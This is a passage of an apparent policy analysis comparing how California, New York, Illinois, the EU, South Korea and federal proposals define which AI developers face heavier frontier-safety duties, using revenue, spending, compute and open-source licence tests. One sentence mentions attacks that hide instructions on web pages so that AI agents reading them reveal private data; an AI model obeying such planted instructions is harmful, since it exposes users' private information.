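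Brock and Evans (1985) make a more formal case for exemptions in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. In their model, a regulator taxes firms to reduce the harm they cause others, but collecting the tax costs both the firms and the regulator money. Firms differ in size because they have unequal access to a scarce resource, which they take to be managerial talent. When compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, lighter rules for small firms may in certain circumstances be "Pareto-superior", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses.

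The idea of a scarce input applies well to AI, where a young laboratory's scarcest resource may be the attention of its best researchers. The savings for the regulator don't carry over, because an agency that supervises 100,000 workshops saves a great deal by ignoring the smallest 90,000, but one that supervises 30 developers saves very little by ignoring ten. A regulator also can't tax the risk of a catastrophe as it taxes smoke, since nobody can measure how much risk each company produces in a year.

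*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because they are exempt and partly because the exemption shifts harmful business to them.

### Neil Chilson's criticism and the replies to it

Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, criticized the carve-out for smaller developers in *More on SB 53*, published shortly before the bill passed. His main objection was that the carve-out contradicts the bill's rationale. He argued that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it," so the developer's revenue is irrelevant if legislators fear what the model can do.

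The burden on Larkspur is a few percent of the cost of a training run, which isn't large relative to the risk. Chilson therefore has a strong argument against the usual reply that a law can weigh risk against burden. However, he thinks that the risks are small and that SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, so he isn't asking California to extend the duties to start-ups. Someone who accepts his logic but not his view of the risks would remove the revenue test and keep the duties.

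He also objected that the test counts revenue from any business. He cited a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital groups and retailers. He argued that SB 53 discourages these companies, at the margin, from building their own frontier models. He mostly answered this objection himself, because he expected nearly all of them to license a model from someone else with or without the law, given how expensive it is to build one.

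A third worry is that large companies will pay exempt ones to do the regulated work. Suppose Halden, the imaginary supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue, pays Larkspur $200 million to train a frontier model. The fee would bring Larkspur's revenue to $230 million, still well below the line, so the heavier duties may apply to nobody. The state could argue that Halden "initiated the training" by commissioning it, which would make Halden a large frontier developer, but the statute doesn't settle the point. The affiliate rule wouldn't apply unless the contract gave Halden control over Larkspur.

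Chilson concedes a practical case for the carve-out. He writes that compliance programmes on this scale are expensive, though he gives no figure, and that exempting smaller firms may stop the law from becoming a "moat" that protects established companies. The exemption might also encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs. He nonetheless advises companies that rely on the carve-out to plan as if it will narrow or disappear. A start-up that takes this advice will build much of the compliance programme anyway, so the exemption will save it less money.

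His remaining objection is that the sudden jump in obligations at a threshold gives companies a reason to stop growing, which leaves the largest firms with fewer challengers. He cites France's 50-employee threshold, which economists have studied closely without agreeing on its effects.

### France's 50-employee threshold

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and take on several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these rules cost. Its main results come from about 200,000 manufacturers.

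In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, following a curve called a power law. In the French records, there are too many firms with 49 employees and too few with slightly more than 50. Above about 59 employees, the smooth curve resumes at a lower level. The excess at 49 shows that some firms limit their size to stay under the threshold, and the lower curve suggests that firms above it are smaller than they would otherwise be. Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost that would have caused distortions of this size.

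They found that the rules act like a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, given that French wages don't fall easily, or 1.3 percent if wages could adjust freely. Workers lost the most and large firms lost less, while small firms gained because they paid lower wages without bearing the burden of the rules. Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold. Of firms with 49 employees, 12 percent had exactly the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47.

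Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, challenged this picture by suggesting that many firms grew past the threshold without declaring it. Employers report the headcounts in the tax records themselves, and a wrong figure carries no tax penalty. When Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent just where the true number reached 50. The share of firms with a works council also followed the declared number, rising from about 25 to 60 percent when it passed 49.

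In a companion paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) concluded that the threshold may have only limited effects on growth, and that its cost may be lower than earlier studies found. Garicano and colleagues had already repeated their estimates with payroll data and got similar results. They say their estimate depends mostly on the lower curve among larger firms and less on the spike. So the disappearance of the spike weakens the evidence that firms stopped hiring at 49, but it doesn't by itself refute the estimate of a 2.3 percent tax.

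The 3.4 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI laws. French labour rules cost a firm more with every worker it adds, whereas most duties in SB 53 cost about the same at $600 million in revenue as at $60 billion. In Garicano and colleagues' model, a purely fixed cost still makes some firms stop just below the threshold, but it doesn't shrink firms well above it. Shrinkage among those larger firms accounts for much of the French loss.

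A fixed compliance cost also gives few AI companies a reason to keep their revenue below the $500 million threshold. Suppose the heavier duties cost $7 million a year and a developer keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales. Giving up more than $14 million in sales would then cost more than complying, so only a company whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $514 million would gain by staying below the threshold. Anthropic's revenue went from below that range to above it in 2025. With only a few dozen developers, there may be no company in that range in some years.

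The lesson about declarations does apply to the AI laws, because developers also judge their own size and those that consider themselves small file nothing. But France had about 2.2 million firms to monitor, while a state with a few dozen frontier developers could ask each of them for last year's accounts.

### American companies that stayed under $75 million

The American audit rule, Section 404, is closer to the AI laws because much of its cost is fixed and Illinois now requires an audit too. Regulators repeatedly postponed the rule for companies whose "public float", the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. Gao and colleagues asked whether the postponements gave companies a reason to stay under that figure.

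They collected 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth $150 million or less, from before the law (1999 to 2001) and after the first postponement (2003 to 2005). They compared companies under the line with companies that had already crossed it. The second group is a useful control because those companies had to shrink drastically to get back out and had little to gain from staying near $75 million. Then they checked whether the gap between the groups changed between the two periods.

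The exemption raised the probability that a company would still be under $75 million a year later by 8.5 percentage points, in a sample where 77 percent of companies stayed under. Companies below the threshold invested less, made fewer acquisitions and paid more cash to shareholders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter before the measuring date, which would have lowered their share price in time for the measurement. In the final version of the study, Gao and colleagues reported no evidence that managers were protecting their own freedom from scrutiny.

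The journal version of a later study reports that companies that had to comply with the rule didn't reduce investment relative to companies that didn't yet have to. The study compared companies just above $75 million in 2002, which had to comply from 2004, with companies just below, which had until the end of 2007, according to *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). The finding contradicts Gao and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because companies below the line are a poor comparison if they were cutting investment to stay there.

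AI developers could copy the timing tricks, for example by pushing a December contract into January, but they are much less likely to copy the cuts in investment. A small listed company with modest prospects can stay at $70 million for years without upsetting its investors, but investors in an AI start-up are paying for growth. If they value a company at 20 times its revenue, holding back $20 million in sales would take $400 million off its value to save $7 million in compliance costs.

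The American experience with Section 404 gives more support to exempting small developers from audits than from the other duties. When it took effect, too few auditors understood it, and small companies had to compete with large ones for their time. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that audit fees doubled for small companies in their first year of compliance. AI safety auditing is newer than financial auditing. California's Assembly committee wanted to delay audits until 2030 to give the field time to grow, whereas the first audits in Illinois can be due in 2028. A start-up competing with Google for one of the few qualified auditors would probably pay a high price or wait a long time. A temporary exemption would deal with that shortage, but the Illinois exemption is permanent and depends on revenue, so it will still apply once there are enough auditors.

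### Mid-sized companies and cheaper training runs

Exempting the smallest firms leaves the heaviest relative burden on those just above them. *Regulation and small business*, a survey by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, found that uniform rules burden small businesses more relative to their size, and that lighter tiers can raise a regulation's net benefit but discourage growth. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, reports that US compliance costs peak among mid-sized firms, because small firms are exempt from many rules and large ones can spread the work over specialised staff. Its study counts only wages and equipment as costs, and doesn't measure the rules' benefits.

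Under the AI laws, a mid-sized developer with about $600 million in revenue gets no relief. It has the same duties as Google and far fewer people to carry them out. If the aim is to help challengers compete with the largest companies, this developer has a better claim to relief than a laboratory with no sales and $7 billion in the bank.

The revenue test will protect more companies that really are small as training gets cheaper. On the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite, a training run that costs $140 million in 2026 will cost about $37 million in 2030. The same $7 million in yearly compliance costs would then equal 19 percent of the run's cost instead of 5 percent. On their lower estimate, the run would cost only about $10 million in 2030, and a year's compliance would equal 70 percent of that. A university spin-off or a 30-person company could then cross the threshold, and the full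 set of duties might well stop it from attempting the run.

Legislators could instead spare those small companies by raising the compute threshold. This wouldn't exempt a rich frontier laboratory just because it has few customers, but it would exempt the small companies from the basic duties as well.

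## Would another measure of size work better than revenue?

A test based on a developer's spending would cover well-funded laboratories that the revenue test misses, but it would be harder to apply. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, which provides a way to compare the two tests.

### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under section 22757.14 of the Act (as published by AGORA), "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced frontier developers". That instruction doesn't mention revenue, so the Department can recommend a different measure.

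The Department must weigh three practical qualities of any definition. Developers should be able to tell, before they train or release a model, whether the definition will cover them. The test should be simple, and people other than the developer should be able to check the result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls these qualities determination time, measurability and external verifiability. It warns that when organisations alone decide whether a rule covers them, very few may comply, and cites an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

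Revenue does well on the first two qualities. A developer can tell its status for most of the year from last year's accounts, and most companies need only one number to do so, although "gross revenues" and "control" remain undefined. Revenue does badly on the third quality, since private companies seldom publish accounts. It also fits poorly with the instruction to cover well-resourced developers, because it can understate a developer's resources. Anthropic, for example, spent about $3.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of only $386 million.

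The California Department of Technology took comments on all three definitions through an online form until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It doesn't appear to have published its first review yet. The state's register of official reports showed no filing as of August 2026 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

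In November 2026 Governor Newsom released separate recommendations from a panel of four experts. The recommendations would let state officials order the emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems, require independent auditors to test models, and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of the recommendations in that account would change how the state measures a developer's size. If the Legislature applied the new powers only to large frontier developers, a laboratory with little revenue would be exempt from audits, shutdown orders and the duty to publish a safety framework.

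### Should the law cover companies or models?

The choice of measure reflects a dispute over whether frontier AI laws should apply to companies or to models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating companies. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

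Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger and is becoming a worse one. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. They also ask what should count as training compute when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, restarts a failed run from an earlier point, or builds a model that keeps learning after release. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

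The criticism of compute is sound, but a spending test would need similar rules about what counts. Legislators would have to decide whether research spending includes a chip designer's salary or the cost of generating training data. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, these decisions would matter less for the largest developers, whose budgets are so far above the $1 billion threshold that no reasonable accounting rule would take them below it.

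Their second argument is that many dangers come from how a company operates, whichever model is involved. A thief might steal an algorithm that lets a rival train powerful models, or an employee might sabotage internal safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but can provide instructions for making a biological weapon. A rule based on examining each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

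This is a good reason for company-wide duties, but it doesn't show that a law needs a company-wide test to decide who has them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a statute could combine a model-based trigger with company-wide duties, and call this a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after their paper appeared, has roughly that design, because a large developer's framework must cover its security and governance as well as its models.

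Their third argument is that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so a company-based test needs fewer updates. The group of leading companies may change slowly, but their finances can change very quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and Safe Superintelligence raised $7 billion in about two years.

The California working group reached almost the opposite conclusion, calling generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". It worried that they miss small but influential developers, such as DeepSeek, and catch large companies in other industries. This criticism has less force against SB 53's revenue test, because the law's compute threshold excluded DeepSeek anyway and spares companies that are only experimenting with AI. The group also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by headcount, a problem that measuring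 spending would have avoided.

The two positions are closer than they look. The working group warned against "customary developer-level metrics" that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and spending on AI research is not one of those. It also advised legislators to match each threshold to its purpose, and said that an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if the purpose is to encourage start-ups. Its report therefore gives some support to using a revenue test to help small businesses, but none to treating revenue as a sign that a model is safe.

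A law could also cover developers based on their models' capabilities rather than on size. The working group found tests of dangerous capabilities promising but doubted that existing ones were reliable enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer has a reason not to run such a test if a dangerous result would bring it under the law. A size test avoids this problem because a company can't escape it by learning less about its own model.

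### Spending on research

Research spending comes closest to what SB 53 means by "well-resourced". An investor-funded laboratory spends heavily on research before it has any customers, so a spending test can cover it years before a revenue test does. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording also shortens the delay that lets a fast-growing company keep lighter duties until January, by covering a company as soon as it plans to spend more than $1 billion in the current year.

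Planned spending is harder to prove than actual spending, though. A start-up could approve a budget of $950 million in January and another $200 million in June, then claim it had never planned to spend the full amount. A simpler rule would apply from the day a company's actual spending passes the threshold.

The test is easy to apply to a laboratory that does only AI research. At a large software company, accountants would have to split the salary of an engineer who works on both a general-purpose model and a search engine. Listed American companies publish their total research spending but don't have to show how much of it goes to AI, so outsiders could check their figures only roughly. A private laboratory might publish nothing.

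Companies could also divide the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. But their sample definition covers a single "individual or entity", so a legislature would have to add a rule that combines affiliates' spending, as SB 53 does for revenue.

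Another drawback is that safety research counts as research spending. A laboratory that spends $990 million a year could cross the threshold by spending another $20 million on safety testers. Legislators could exclude safety work, but companies would then have a reason to relabel other research as safety work.

The dollar threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. A research-spending test set at $1 billion would exempt Larkspur, the imaginary start-up that spent $140 million on a training run, just as the revenue test does. Larkspur's research budget would have to be about seven times the cost of that run to reach the threshold.

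### Spending on computing power

Some legislators and advocacy groups would count only what a developer pays for computing power, as New York did before it adopted California's test. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal law with this kind of test in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The law would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models.

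A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, also counts computing costs. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing power to develop a model and more than $100 million on models in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank. CSIS suggests the low $5 million threshold is aimed at models like DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. That threshold would also cover the $8 million phone version that the imaginary company Northgate made by distilling its chatbot, which the three state laws probably miss.

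Developers can usually predict the result of a computing-cost test, because they must budget for computing power before they train a model. ARI's twelve-month window could still bring a company under the law partway through a project. A laboratory that spends $12 million a month on training would pass $100 million in the ninth month.

Spending on computing power is easier to verify than research spending, at least when a laboratory rents its chips, because a regulator can check the laboratory's figure against the cloud company's record of the bill. The laboratories that most clearly fall below the revenue threshold are young companies, many of which rent. A company like Google trains on its own chips and has no bill, so the law would need an assumed price, as New York's original Act had, although Google would exceed any plausible threshold anyway.

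A threshold of $100 million would nonetheless exempt very few frontier developers today. A run of 10^26 operations costs somewhere between $60 million and $140 million. Many companies that cross the compute threshold would therefore cross the spending threshold in the same year. SB 1047's $100 million cost floor had the same weakness. The spending threshold would exempt more companies as chips get cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $37 million in 2030, a company that trains one such model a year would fall below $100 million, while one that trains three would spend $111 million and remain covered.

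### Capital spending, users and combined tests

Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Listed companies publish the total, and a huge data centre is hard to hide. But the measure misses laboratories that rent these assets, and it varies from year to year. A company that buys $1.2 billion of chips in 2026 and uses them until 2030 might exceed a $1 billion threshold in only one of those years. Capital spending would work badly as the only test.

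The number of users does worst on SB 53's first criterion, because nobody can know it before a model is released. The number also depends on whether a law counts registered accounts, daily visitors or people who reach the model through another company's app. The California working group noted that developers may not know how many people use their models, especially if the models are open. A laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research has no outside users.

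User numbers are a better guide than revenue to how much damage a failure could do once many people depend on a system. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks that hide instructions on a web page to make AI agents reading it reveal private data. One such weakness could affect thousands of businesses, even if the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon. The state laws focus on catastrophes, many of which don't require a large customer base, so a user test would work better as an additional way to cover companies than as a way to exempt them.

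Tests can also be combined so that a company counts as large if it meets any one of them. Anthropic suggested this in its July 2025 proposal for a transparency law, with example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Under those thresholds, Anthropic would have counted as large throughout 2025, while SB 53's test would have put it in the lower tier. A combined test requires more calculations, but a company far above one threshold doesn't need to calculate the others.

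### A laboratory with $6 billion and no revenue

Tarn is an imaginary laboratory with 90 employees, $6 billion from investors, no product and no revenue. In 2026 it spends $600 million on rented computing power, including $140 million for one model trained with just over 10^26 operations. It also spends $150 million on research staff and $40 million on its own equipment. It plans to spend $1.3 billion on research in 2027. The table applies each test to Tarn at the start of that year and assumes that Anthropic's figures refer to the previous year.

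| Test | Tarn's figures | Would Tarn have the heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million (the three state laws) | $0 | No |
| AI research spending above $1 billion, last year or planned (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | $750 million last year, $1.3 billion planned | Yes, because of its plans |
| Over $100 million in computing costs for frontier models (New York's original Act) | $140 million | Yes |
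| At least $100 million spent on training in the past year (ARI) | At least $140 million | Yes |
| Revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion (Anthropic) | $0, $750 million and $40 million | No |
| Any minimum number of users | None | No |

The computing-cost tests cover Tarn most reliably, but they also cover Larkspur, whose $140 million run leaves it with far less money to spare. Distinguishing the two would require a higher threshold. For example, California could keep its revenue test and also treat a frontier developer as large if it spends more than $500 million a year on computing power for AI development, including experiments. Tarn would then count as large, but Larkspur would not.

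That rule fits the phrase "well-resourced" better than revenue alone, and cloud bills would make it easier to check. Its main drawback is that it would be more complicated for developers that own their chips. It would still not cover a company that trained one dangerous model cheaply and spent little on anything else.

A law could instead measure size by assets. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets already face extra scrutiny under American law, an example the California working group cites. Tarn would begin 2027 with more than $5 billion in the bank, and outsiders could roughly check its assets because news reports often reveal large investments. But a laboratory's assets shrink as it spends them, so Tarn could fall below an assets threshold just after buying the computing power for its most dangerous model.

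### Size rules in the European Union

The EU doesn't use a company's size to decide who must manage systemic risk. A 20-person laboratory that releases a systemic-risk model in Europe has the same four main duties as Google: evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS put about 18 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in May 2026, with only three above 10^26.

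Size matters more to how a company complies. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, call for simpler ways for small and medium-sized enterprises to comply with the rules on general-purpose models. Article 56 requires reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect differences in companies' size and capacity. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary guide to compliance, lets smaller signatories ask the EU's AI Office for help with some measures.

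According to CSIS, the Code requires companies to use outside evaluators for systemic-risk models unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find adequate experts. The second exception doesn't depend on size, but it could help a start-up that can't compete with Google for scarce evaluators.

The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies that break most of its rules. As adopted in 2024, its separate article on general-purpose models does not. A provider of these models can face a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Tarn has no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million.

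Like the revenue test, the EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise can count a company as small even if it has a lot of money. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in total assets. Tarn qualifies despite its billions because it needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. The mistake does less harm than in California, since Tarn would still have every systemic-risk duty if it released its model in Europe.

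The definition handles investors better than the American laws do. If another company owns between 25 and 50 percent of a business, the EU normally adds that percentage of the owner's figures to the business's own. The percentage is the owner's share of capital or of votes, whichever is larger. If a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owned 30 percent of a laboratory, the laboratory's total would include $30 billion from its investor, even if the shares carried no votes. A similar rule in California would remove much of the uncertainty about large minority investors.

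The Commission's proposal for the EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, extended several reliefs for small companies to "small mid-caps". These have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. The reliefs included simpler paperwork and lower fines, mostly for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. They did not include an exemption from the duties for systemic-risk models.

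The AI Act also uses size to extend its systemic-risk rules to more models. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic-risk model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's capabilities and its number of users. The Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model trained with relatively little compute could therefore become subject to the strictest duties if it became popular. None of the three American state laws gives officials that power.

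### South Korea's thresholds for foreign companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses size for a narrower purpose. Some foreign AI companies without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative, whom regulators can contact and who handles certain safety filings. A company needs one if it meets any of three thresholds in the Act's enforcement decree:

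- Total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year.
- At least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in sales of AI services in the previous year.
- An average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year.

The second threshold is far lower than California's, but it triggers a much smaller duty. Tarn would meet none of the three. That result makes sense for this duty, because the government has little reason to require a local contact from a foreign laboratory that sells nothing and has no Korean users. The Korean law's safety duties for the largest models depend instead on training compute, starting at 10^26 operations.

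### Federal proposals and the future of the state tests

Congress could replace the states' tests with one of its own. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026, which Khan (2026) reviews line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group. The proposal would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, require "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year, and override state laws that address the same frontier safety risks.

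The blueprint uses the states' term for large companies but, as Khan points out, does not define the threshold. OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Khan calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered" because it depends on where the line falls and who pays for compliance. Without such protection, a start-up could face the full cost of audits and government evaluations just as it tries to compete with the largest developers.

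Overriding state law could also remove duties that smaller developers already have. If Congress overrode the state laws and covered only companies above the $500 million revenue threshold, Tarn would no longer have to publish a basic transparency report or report critical safety incidents. Congress would have to include a lower tier to avoid this. Khan warns of a similar gap if Congress overrides the state laws years before the federal government is ready to carry out the evaluations meant to replace them.

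ARI's proposal would leave more state law in place. A company could satisfy a state requirement by obeying a federal one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Tarn would therefore have federal duties while still counting as a smaller frontier developer under California's law. If a company had $600 million in revenue, trained a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million, and spent nothing else on training that year, it would have no duties under ARI's law but the full set under California's.

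Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released another proposal in June 2026, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It includes incident reporting and would provide roughly $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI models, according to Khan. Until Congress passes a bill, no federal definition of a large developer overrides the states' definitions.

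No federal law appears to have displaced the state tests so far. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it, according to CSIS. President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In November 2026, Newsom still described California's work as filling a vacuum left by the federal government, and New York was preparing to enforce its law from January.

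A federal definition could change California's test even if Congress did not override state laws. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that this fits the Act's purposes. If Congress adopted ARI's $100 million spending threshold, the Department would have a strong reason to recommend it, and the Legislature would then have to decide whether to drop the revenue test.

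## What does the EU's open-source exemption waive, and when does it lapse?

The second test in the EU AI Act is the licence under which a developer releases its model, regardless of the developer's revenue. Releasing a model as open source exempts the developer from two documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The developer loses these exemptions and takes on additional safety duties if the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

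### Duties removed and duties kept

The Act puts these duties on the "provider", normally the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. If Meta uploads a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face, Meta, not the repository, is the provider.

As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only do one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not covered by these rules even if it took more operations than that to train. The exemption therefore matters mainly for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

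The table combines the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the rule on representatives in Article 54 (as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu), and the extra duties for systemic-risk models summarised in the Commission's answers to common questions.

| Duty | Other general-purpose model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
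| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | No | No | Yes |
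| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation describes how the provider trained and tested the model and includes the results of its evaluations. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and deals with the authorities. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

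The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models contribute to research and innovation, and that a model whose parameters anyone can download is already fairly transparent. The transparency argument works well for the information that other companies need, because to qualify, a developer must publish its model's capabilities, limitations and the technical means of building it into a product. It works less well for the technical documentation, because the developer doesn't have to publish its test results or explain how it trained the model. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they can't work out the training process from the parameters.

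An open licence also reveals little about the training data, so the two copyright-related duties remain. The developer must still respect any rights that authors and publishers have reserved against data mining.

Wren is an imaginary Canadian company with 15 employees and a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations. Wren needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content whatever its licence. Unless the licence qualifies for the exemption, it must also write two sets of documents and pay a representative. Either way, these rules don't require Wren to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The licence test therefore matters much less for safety than the American revenue test, which determines whether a developer above 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework.

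### What counts as open source

AI companies use "open source" loosely, often for models with restrictive licences. The European Commission sets three conditions in its guidelines:

- The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The developer doesn't require payment for any of this.
- The developer publishes the parameters, the model's architecture and information on how to use it.

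The training data and the training code can stay secret. The next table applies the conditions to four ways Wren could release its model.

| How Wren releases the model | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, and Wren sells optional hosting | Yes | Customers can use the model fully without buying anything |
| Anyone can download it, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, as with Meta's Llama models | No | The licence restricts use by number of users |
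| Anyone can download it for research, but businesses must pay | No | The licence restricts commercial use, and Wren charges for it |
| It runs only on Wren's own servers, and users pay a subscription | No | Access costs money, and the parameters aren't public |

Wren could offer optional paid hosting and sell a premium version with more features, and still keep the exemption. It would lose the exemption if people could reach the model only through its paid service. The same would apply if that service were free but showed users paid advertisements, because the Commission treats advertising as a form of payment.

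The cap of 700 million monthly users disqualifies the Llama-type licence, because the Commission requires all four rights for everyone. This is strict, since only a few of the world's largest companies have that many users and the cap makes no difference to a hospital or a start-up. Wren could easily fix this by deleting the clause, whereas a company just above California's $500 million revenue line would have to give up sales or rearrange its accounts.

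Some restrictions are allowed. Wren can ask users to credit it and to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also ban uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular users. A ban on designing pathogens would probably be allowed, but a ban on building products that compete with Wren would not.

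The guidelines aren't entirely consistent on this point, since another paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond those on credit and sharing. They also aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that bans many uses of its model therefore can't be sure it qualifies for the exemption.

Collecting personal data can also count as payment. Wren may check the identity of people who download the model if it does so strictly for security, but it loses the exemption if it also uses their details for marketing.

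### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

According to the Act's preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open-source licence are not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" with the stricter duties once a model presents a systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to such a model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

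Developers estimate the compute themselves. Under the guidelines, they should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, at any numerical precision. This includes later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, which is training text produced by another model. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent, provided developers document their method and assumptions.

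A developer should make its first estimate of training compute before the main training run starts. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes 10^25 operations or after it learns that the model will. Since companies plan large runs well in advance, the deadline can fall before training has finished.

The developer can use the notification to argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard rises as AI improves. A developer whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could therefore submit benchmark scores to show that the model was well behind the leading ones.

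The burden of proof is on the developer, and pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The developer must comply with the stricter duties while it waits for a decision. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end on the day it informs the developer. An open-source model would then presumably regain its exemption, because nothing else would disqualify it.

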